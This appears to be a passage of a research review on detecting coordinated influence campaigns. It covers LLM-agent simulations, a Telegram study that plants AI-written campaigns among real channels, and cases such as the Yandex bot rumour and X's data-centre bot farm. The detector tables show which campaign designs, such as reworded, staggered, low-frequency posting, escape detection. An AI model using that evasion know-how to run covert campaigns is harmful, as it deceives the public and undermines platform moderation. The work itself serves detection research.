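The 50-user simulation is useful for comparing one set of instructions with another, but it can't show how easy such a campaign would be to find on a real platform. A fifth of the users belonged to the campaign, a far higher share than on any real platform, and no moderators were trying to remove them. Orlando and colleagues also didn't test a detector. The results depended on one model and one hashtag, and smaller models often failed to write usable campaign posts.

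Density depends especially on the size of the group. Ten agents have only 90 possible links, counting both directions, so a density of 0.90 means 81 of them occurred and planning could add few more. In a larger simulation with 500 users, 100 of them campaign agents, density was only 0.028 with a shared goal, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with planning. Text similarity hardly depended on size. It was 0.86, 0.91 and 0.90 in the same three conditions.

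Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated whole campaigns on a much larger scale. They ran 13 pairs of simulations for each of two designs, with 10,000 simulated civilians in every run and 1,000 campaign agents in one run of each pair. When the agents were present, average opinion moved between 0.13 and 0.34 points further in the campaign's direction on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers chose the formula that turned each exposure into a change of opinion, so, as they point out, these numbers don't estimate real persuasion. The software also handled a run with 100,000 civilians.

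IO Factory doesn't test detection either, but it records which civilians encountered which posts. Researchers could use those records to build audience profiles for accounts whose operator they know. The simulated feed would still produce those audiences, so a test on them might mostly show how the feed works.

### Planting campaigns among real channels

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is mainly about detection. The researchers collected 1,074,018 messages that 195 public channels posted on Telegram, a messaging app, between March and August 2025. The messages were mostly in English and Russian, and about a fifth concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran. Telegram doesn't publish lists of networks it has removed, so the data contained no known operation to look for. The researchers planted their own in a copy of the data and posted nothing to Telegram.

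Each planted channel imitated the writing style of a real one. Every day it published ten ordinary posts about that day's headlines and usually four more that pushed an invented claim. The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the text.

The campaigns came in 20 versions with 5, 10 or 20 channels. In some versions, every channel posted the same text. In others, each channel reworded the claim, restated it in its borrowed voice, or wrote in either English or Russian. The channels posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Some claims named an invented organisation, while others were vague rumours with no distinctive name. The researchers generated each version three times and averaged the results.

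They tried five detectors, each of which looks for a different kind of match between two channels:

- **Identical text:** the same text within an hour, not counting Telegram's labelled forwards.
- **Shared links:** the same web address within an hour.
- **Synchrony:** posts in the same two-minute periods more often than the channels' activity would predict.
- **Word overlap:** many of the same words and word pairs within six hours.
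- **Semantic similarity:** nearly the same meaning within six hours. A multilingual language model converts each post into a list of numbers, so that an English post and its Russian translation get similar lists.

Busy news channels produce many matches simply because they cover the same events. For the detectors that count matching posts, the researchers therefore adjusted for volume:

wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ ÷ √(nᵢnⱼ)

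Here cᵢⱼ is the number of matching pairs of posts between channels i and j, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts they published. Two small channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.20, while two large channels with 5,000 posts each and 200 matches would score only 0.04. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five highest pair scores.

### What the detectors caught

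The table gives AUCs for some of the campaigns. Unless otherwise noted, each campaign had ten channels, no links and four campaign posts per channel a day. The last column gives the share of a campaign's channels that an analyst would find by reading only the semantic detector's top-ranked channels, up to the number in the campaign. Because the analyst reads as many channels as the campaign contains, this share is both recall and precision.

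| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Word overlap | Semantic similarity | Found at top of semantic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, synchronised | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copied, staggered | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, synchronised | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, staggered | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
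| The same, 5 channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The same, 20 channels | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, staggered, with link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Two languages, staggered | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Borrowed voices, staggered, during the June war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 87% |
| Reworded, staggered, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
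| Borrowed voices, staggered, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Detectors based on identical text, shared links or synchrony each worked only when the campaign left that particular trace. Otherwise they did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. An AUC of 0.41 means that real channels scored higher than planted ones more often than not, presumably because real news channels sometimes publish the same text. These results quantify the concern about AI rewording, at least for one model and one set of channels.

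Word overlap declined more gradually. It was weakest for the five-channel campaign and did somewhat worse during the June war, when real channels posted much more about the same events.

Semantic similarity found every campaign that posted four times a day, whether it wrote in one language or two, but missed the campaigns that posted once a day. Its AUC for those was 0.94, which means that a typical planted channel ranked above 94% of the 195 real ones. The other 12 or so real channels were enough to fill the top ten places, so an analyst who read the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one planted channel.

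Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set a threshold for each campaign that caught 80% of its channels, and counted how many real channels exceeded it. For campaigns with four posts a day, the semantic detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the borrowed-voice campaign with one post a day, it wrongly flagged 16.6%, or about 32 channels, to catch eight planted ones. If 1% of a platform's channels belonged to a campaign, at least 73% of the flags would be correct for the four-post campaigns, but only 5% for the borrowed-voice campaign. An investigator couldn't set the threshold this way, because it requires knowing which channels are in the campaign.

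I'd treat even the good results with some caution, because of the ordinary posts.

One model wrote all the planted channels' posts in response to the same headlines, so the channels may have resembled one another even without the invented claim. Most of those headlines came from Russian state outlets, which could have made the posts even less varied. None of the 20 versions contained only ordinary posts, so the results don't show how much of the detector's success came from the campaign itself.

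### Why quiet campaigns are harder to find

Posting less often makes each pair of campaign channels look less alike, and there is a limit to how weak that resemblance can be before the group is lost. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out where the limit lies. They imagine a table with a score for every pair of accounts, in which the pairs within one hidden group have higher scores on average. If a detector could check every possible group of k accounts among n, it would reliably notice that a group existed once the average increase exceeded about

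2 × √(log(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1))

The increase is measured in standard deviations of the scores for unrelated pairs. Among 200 channels, the limit is 1.92 for a group of 5, 1.15 for a group of 10 and 0.70 for a group of 20. Small groups therefore need a much stronger resemblance, which is consistent with word overlap improving from 0.63 to 0.95 as the reworded campaign grew.

The formula is only a rough guide to the Telegram results, because it describes very large populations and assumes that the pair scores are independent. Checking every group of ten is also impossible in practice, since 200 channels contain about 22 quadrillion of them, and faster methods can need a stronger signal. Identifying the accounts in the group is at least as hard as detecting that the group exists.

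Iannucci and colleagues then examined 26 known operations, using the timing of seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or replying to a post. Their methods nearly always found a group of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, even when that group wasn't the operation. Finding such a group is therefore poor evidence that its accounts belong to the operation.

The results depended heavily on what they counted as chance. One version of their test adjusted for each account's usual active hours, and another for the surge of attention that follows a popular post. The two versions attributed different parts of the shared timing to coordination, and the choice between them often changed whether an operation seemed detectable.

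### Which real channels the detectors flagged

The semantic detector's mistakes fell unevenly across political perspectives. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set it to catch 80% of the borrowed-voice campaign with one post a day, it flagged these shares of real channels:

| Perspective | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% |
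| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The word-overlap detector showed a different pattern. During the June war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), 56% of the intelligence aggregators and 8% of the Palestinian or Arab channels.

Israeli channels went from least flagged to most flagged when the detector and campaign changed, so the errors don't consistently favour one side. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the detectors flag channels that relay the same sources. An aggregator that passes on every news agency report will resemble other aggregators, whatever its politics. If a platform used such a detector to remove accounts, the consequences would still be political, because it would remove far more accounts from some communities than from others.

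The researchers counted every real channel as innocent, but nobody knows which of them were coordinating in 2025. If some of the flagged state-aligned channels were working together, the true error rate would be lower.

### Why every detector failed inside the simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated copy of the Telegram channels. It had 100 channels run by Qwen2.5-72B, each modelled on a real channel's posts and habits, and 20 state-linked channels whose real messages the researchers replayed. They added campaign channels to this copy and ran the same detectors on it.

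In some ways the copy was realistic. Over the first 24 days of June 2025, its daily volume of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.93 with the real volume, compared with 0.81 for a simple statistical model. Nobody told the simulated channels that a war had started, yet their posts about the conflict roughly tripled on its first day. Posts about it on the real channels rose more than tenfold.

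None of the detectors worked there. Semantic similarity had identified the reworded campaign perfectly among real channels, but here its AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 others, only a little better than the 96 or so expected from flagging channels at random.

The campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day in the simulation, compared with 10 in the real data, which diluted the campaign. The similarity between background channels mattered much more. With no campaign present, the median channel had a semantic suspicion score of 6.1 in the simulation and 0.14 in the real data. One model wrote about the same news for 100 simulated channels, so they kept publishing posts with nearly the same meaning. The actual campaign couldn't stand out because these channels already looked coordinated.

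Other research suggests this is a general problem with simulated populations. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), language models tend to act as an "average persona". In one comparison, a model chose the popular numbers 33, 50 and 66 much as people did, but chose less popular numbers far less often than people did.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated networks in which different models played the same characters. They could identify the model from an agent's wording with 92% accuracy, and the character with 33%. The second figure is 14 times better than chance, so the characters also affected the wording, but much less distinctly than the models did. They studied wording and not meaning, so this only partly explains the Telegram result. It also suggests another source of false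 links, since two unrelated operators who use the same model may sound alike.

Testing semantic detectors against AI-written "ordinary users" can give a badly misleading answer, so their failure in the simulation doesn't mean that they fail on real platforms today. If more genuine channels start using language models to write or reword their posts, real platforms could also become more uniform, and the detectors might do worse there too.

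The simulation produced another kind of false match, in which the semantic detector flagged channels that repeated the campaign's claim but were not run by its operator. When some simulated channels followed the campaign, 15 channels in each run of the reworded campaign repeated its claim in their own words within a day of seeing it. In each run, 11 of these 15 were among the 64 to 66 channels that the detector wrongly flagged. When no channels followed the campaign, none repeated its claim this way.

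### What this implies for topics and audiences

Semantic similarity matches posts that make nearly the same claim within six hours of each other, which is much more precise than the mix of 25 broad topics the Swiss classifier used. A topic mix would probably have done worse on the planted campaigns, because a label such as "Gaza aid" would also cover much of what the real channels wrote.

The ordinary posts would also have made the channels harder to link by topic. With four campaign posts and ten others a day, the campaign made up 29% of a channel's output. If two such channels had no other topics in common, and each devoted its ordinary posts to a single subject, the cosine similarity of their topic mixes would be 0.14. With one campaign post a day instead of four, it would be 0.01. In the experiment, the ordinary posts followed the same headlines, so the channels' topic mixes would have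 been more similar to each other, but also to those of real news channels.

The Telegram experiment only tested whether a detector could pick out one campaign from its surroundings. It didn't include two operators with the same message or one operator with several messages. In those cases, semantic similarity would probably have grouped the channels by message rather than by operator.

Neither Orlando and colleagues nor Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested topics together with audience profiles. The Telegram data contain only totals, such as the number of views, and no information about individual subscribers. Planting campaigns in old messages can show how their text compares with real text. Even with subscriber data, it couldn't show whom the campaigns would have reached, because no real person saw the planted posts.

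Adding audience evidence to topic evidence could help detect quiet campaigns if the two were independent. Iannucci and colleagues show that combining M independent signals of equal strength divides the resemblance needed for detection by √M, so two signals would reduce it by 29%. But if unrelated accounts with similar topics also tended to have similar audiences, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, the reduction would be only about 5% by the same arithmetic. Measuring that correlation would require a platform's own data on who sees each account's posts.

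## Genuine supporters who share an operation's audience and topics

Yandex, a Russian technology company, lost three data centres to Ukrainian drone attacks between 7 and 11 October 2026. By the next day, people on X were claiming that Russian bots had gone silent. The bots had supposedly been posing as supporters of the German far-right party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK.

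Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examines six of the most widely shared posts promoting the theory, which together had 6.3 million views. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also promoted it. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the apparent support for the theory came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant.

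An outage could in principle reveal which accounts share servers, but nobody had shown that these accounts used Yandex's servers or were Russian.

### What the Yandex outage could reveal

The most cited evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. On 11 October, automated requests from Yandex's network were down to 0.4% of their recent high. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, a program that reads web pages so the search engine can list them.

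In *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* ("Sand in the gears of the disinformation machine?"), Holnburger (2026) attributes part of the confusion to the word "bot", which can mean either a crawler or a fake account that imitates a person. Cloudflare's chart doesn't count fake accounts, but someone put the Reform UK logo beside it and claimed the party's traffic had collapsed. That version got 674,000 views.

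Graphika, which maps online communities, compared the claims with its own data and with public counts from Reddit. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

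This is good evidence that the communities stayed active, but much weaker evidence about who runs the accounts. A few dozen Russian accounts could have disappeared from the AfD communities without noticeably changing the total. Russian operators could also have been using servers that the drones didn't affect.

Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that the monitoring company LetsData saw no break after the strikes in the routines of networks already linked to Russia. One of them had previously spread fake versions of the German newspaper *Die Welt* and was now promoting a fake site of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. If known Russian networks kept posting, the AfD accounts' continued posting can't show that they are genuine, because we'd expect roughly the same whether or not they were.

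### Two hundred fake accounts in a real debate

About six weeks earlier, on 27 August, X announced that it had found "a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts". About 200 of them had posted in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", according to the statement quoted in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Many real people in that debate held the same views as the fake accounts.

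The 200 accounts complained that AI data centres raise household electricity bills, strain the grid and make ordinary families subsidise rich companies. Many Americans agree, and TechRadar points out that real data support many of these concerns. Suppose 100,000 genuine users on X had made the same complaints. A topic filter that caught all 200 fake accounts would flag those users too, and only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Filtering by audience as well might not help much, since the fake accounts were addressing the same Americans as the genuine users.

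X called the accounts "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" but named no operator and didn't explain the connection to China. Nitzberg (2026) quotes that phrase under a much more confident headline, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X also gave no figures for the accounts' reach and didn't say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, asks whether the 200 accounts posting about data centres were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a large spam operation. Some politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 accounts had been manufacturing opposition to data centres.

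X's announcement of the discovery got 3.2 million views, but Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, called the affair a "non-story". *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he searched an archive of posts from suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots and refers to the auctions of the American grid operator PJM. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement.

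Linvill's search covered only one hashtag and found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so other searches may have found more. The topic was useful because few ordinary people post about capacity auctions and X had already connected the hashtag to the network. A search for "electricity prices" would have returned a huge number of genuine complaints.

OpenAI had exposed a similar operation in June, and DiResta thinks it may have been partly the same network. Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for English text, and used VPNs to get around restrictions on ChatGPT in mainland China. OpenAI linked them to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. An Ohio resident with a high electricity bill would share the operation's opinion but probably none of those traits.

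### The most coordinated groups in a British election

The accounts that act most alike in a political debate can be genuine campaigners. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, studied 11.3 million tweets from the month before the vote. They took the 10,782 users who retweeted most, about 1% of all users, and compared which tweets each pair had retweeted.

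They gave popular tweets less weight, because thousands of people might share a party leader's post independently. In the standard version of this weighting, a tweet retweeted by ten of these users counts about nine times as much as one retweeted by 5,000. Two people who share many of the same obscure tweets therefore look more coordinated than two who share the same popular ones.

The team then removed the weakest links between users step by step and watched which communities survived. A coordination value of 0.9 means that only the strongest 10% of links remain. There were seven communities. Four consisted of Conservative supporters, Labour supporters, tactical voters and supporters of the Scottish National Party. The other three were much smaller:

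- campaigners against the "loan charge", a tax on people who had received their pay as loans
- supporters of Backto60, which campaigned for women born in the 1950s who were affected by changes to the state pension age
- users who mainly attacked Labour over allegations of antisemitism

These small groups were the most coordinated. Most of the loan-charge campaigners were still connected at a value of about 0.9, and the most coordinated Backto60 supporters formed a tight cluster at about 0.8. If a platform had removed the most coordinated accounts first in the weeks before the election, it would probably have started with people protesting about their taxes and pensions.

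Nizzoli and colleagues measure similarity, which can't establish that people agreed to act together, and they don't claim to separate genuine coordination from deception. They compared coordination with scores from Botometer, a tool that estimates whether an account is automated, and with Twitter's later suspensions. Neither was closely related to coordination. The loan-charge community had the highest automation scores, so an analyst who combined those scores with the coordination measure might have been especially suspicious of it.

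Among Backto60 supporters, the more coordinated accounts were less likely to have been suspended, which suggests a genuine movement. This is weak evidence, because Twitter could have missed fake accounts or suspended real people.

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues later reused the British data in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). They kept the label "coordinated" but avoided "inauthentic" because the data couldn't establish whether the accounts were authentic. They found that the coordinated accounts had limited influence on how tweets spread.

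### What a comparison group adds

The British study had no separate group of users known to be genuine. When Pantè and colleagues included such a group in their study of thirteen states' operations, the apparent coordination between the operations disappeared. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had originally claimed that there was "intentional, strategic interaction", with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran.

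For retweets and replies, Pantè and colleagues scored how much attention an account from one state's operation paid to another's:

score = (interactions with the other operation ÷ all the account's interactions) × (interactions with the other operation ÷ posts by the other operation)

Suppose an account retweets 20 posts, five of them from another state's operation that published 100 posts. Its score is 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125. An account that retweets thousands of posts, including five from a much larger operation, gets a far lower score. Very active users therefore don't look suspicious simply because they interact with many accounts.

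They calculated the same scores for the comparison users, then used the Mann–Whitney test to see whether the operations' scores tended to be higher. The test is closely related to the AUC because it checks whether a randomly chosen score from the operations is higher than one from the comparison group more than half the time. Other tests compared hashtags, links, text and retweets, including retweets made within ten seconds. If all 197 tests had been independent, chance alone would have produced about ten significant results at the usual threshold, so the team also applied a stricter one.

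This method distinguishes unusual cooperation from a shared conversation, but it doesn't identify deception; Twitter had already decided which accounts belonged to the operations. Some groups were very small, such as the 29 accounts in the Qatari operation, so the tests could have missed weak cooperation. Two governments that agreed to work on different subjects might not have looked similar.

### Comparing suspects with the right people

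An investigator can use the same idea to judge a suspicious account. The comparison accounts, or matched controls, should be genuine and have a similar audience and mix of topics. The investigator then looks for traits that are common in the operation but rare among the controls.

Suppose the investigator has confirmed that the retired teacher who opposes the wind farm is fake, and that another opponent's account opened in the same week as the teacher's. In this invented example, the operator runs one in 50 of the accounts opposing the wind farm, and 60% of the operator's other accounts opened that week. Only 0.5% of all local accounts opened that week, but 3% of the genuine opponents' accounts did, because the council had just published its plans and people joined to complain.

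| | Compared with all local accounts | Compared with genuine opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened that week | 0.5% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 120 | 20 |
| Probability that the operator runs the account | 71% | 29% |

The left-hand column makes an innocent person look guilty because it leaves out the reason so many opponents joined at once. The right-hand column is correct for an account already known to oppose the wind farm. The account's topic doesn't raise the probability further, since all the controls share it.

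A second, independent trait can raise the probability further. If half the operator's accounts use computer-generated portraits, compared with 2% of genuine opponents' accounts, such a portrait has a likelihood ratio of 25. Together, the two traits would raise the probability to 91%. If new users were more likely to choose computer-generated portraits, the traits would not be independent and the probability would be lower.

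Genuine supporters who can serve as controls can be hard to find. Researchers often select them by hashtag and date, which doesn't guarantee a similar audience. Platforms have better audience data, but outsiders may struggle to get it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request both public and internal data, but Holnburger reports that applications take a long time and platforms often refuse them.

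Some of the supposedly genuine controls may also be fake. If one in ten of the controls in the example belonged to the operator, the share of controls opened that week would rise from 3% to 8.7%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to about 7, making the operation harder to recognise.

The British election suggests that the controls should also include organised campaigners. Members of a real pressure group may join on the same day, share the same links and post the same slogan because an organiser asked them to. All of this would look suspicious if they were compared only with unconnected individuals.

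Even when they find a striking difference from the controls, investigators should look for independent evidence, such as shared infrastructure or a false identity. That evidence can be ambiguous too. A shared internet address may belong to a campaign office, and an exile may use a VPN for the same technical reason as a covert operator. Using a pseudonym to avoid retaliation is different from inventing a Texan grandmother to mislead voters. DiResta notes that IP addresses, logins and device data can show that a network operates from China without showing that the Chinese government directs it.

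### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting for this evidence gives an operation time to work. DiResta warns against inflating the importance of failed campaigns, but also writes that "failed operations are still worth disrupting", because fake accounts can build legitimacy if platforms leave them alone. The accounts Linvill found had posted only two or three times each before X suspended them. They may have lacked an audience partly because X acted so quickly, so their lack of an audience isn't a good argument that X should have waited.

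Some operations could also reach many people. When Di Marco and colleagues simulated how messages would spread through retweet networks, accounts in several state operations spread them at least as widely as the same number of centrally placed accounts. In the simulation, every connection was equally likely to pass on a message, so the results reflect the accounts' positions in the network, not how persuasive they were.

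How much evidence a platform should require depends on what it plans to do and how bad each mistake would be. If it cares only about those costs, it should act when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Here p is the probability that the account is fake, C is the harm done by acting against a genuine account, and H is the harm done by leaving a fake one alone. If suspending a real campaigner is nine times as bad as leaving a fake account active, the platform should suspend an account only when p is above 90%. The wind-farm account with two suspicious traits would barely qualify. If a temporary limit on recommendations does as much harm to a genuine user as an unrestricted fake account would do, the threshold for imposing the limit is 50%.

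Someone who expects a covert campaign to swing a close vote will set H higher and want to act sooner. That is reasonable, particularly in the last days before an election, when a correct decision could come too late. But the deadline also raises C, because a genuine campaigner who gets her account back after the vote has lost the chance to influence it.

The conflict is less severe for a platform than for an outside researcher, because a platform can quickly check logins and devices without publishing its suspicions. A researcher with only audience and topic data can pass a lead to the platform, but has much weaker grounds for accusing anyone publicly.

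Platforms can also let others check their decisions afterwards. In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six networks from China and Iran that had targeted the US midterm elections. DiResta, who worked on the analysis, reports that the networks posted 705,864 tweets and 84% of them got no likes. X released no comparable dataset with its announcement about data centres.

### What a wrong accusation costs

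A wrongful suspension can cut off a small campaign group's main way of reaching supporters when it needs them. A public accusation can harm the group even after the suspension ends, because journalists may stop calling, members may leave, and officials have an excuse to ignore the issue it campaigns on.

The debate about data centres shows how this can affect people nobody has accused individually. TechRadar reported that Republicans had asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese operation, although Republicans led 55% of that opposition. DiResta compares this reasoning to the mistake some on the left made after 2016, when they dismissed genuine opponents as "Russian bots". Both cases involved real foreign accounts, which made the accusation easier to believe.

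Models that rely on audience and topics are especially likely to misidentify diaspora groups. An Armenian association in France that supports the Strong Armenia party, for example, would have much the same audience and message as ANO Dialog's covert campaign, and its members might write in Armenian and follow events on Armenian time. A model trained on the covert campaign but on few genuine diaspora groups could easily attribute the association to that campaign, much as the Swiss classifier assigned most of Die Mitte's ads to other parties.

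The association might then lose contact with its members and be suspected of working for Moscow. For exiles who criticise their own government, a false accusation could also give that government a reason to question their relatives at home. Some communities would also suffer more of this harm than others, because a detector can make most of its mistakes in a few political communities, as happened in the Telegram experiment.
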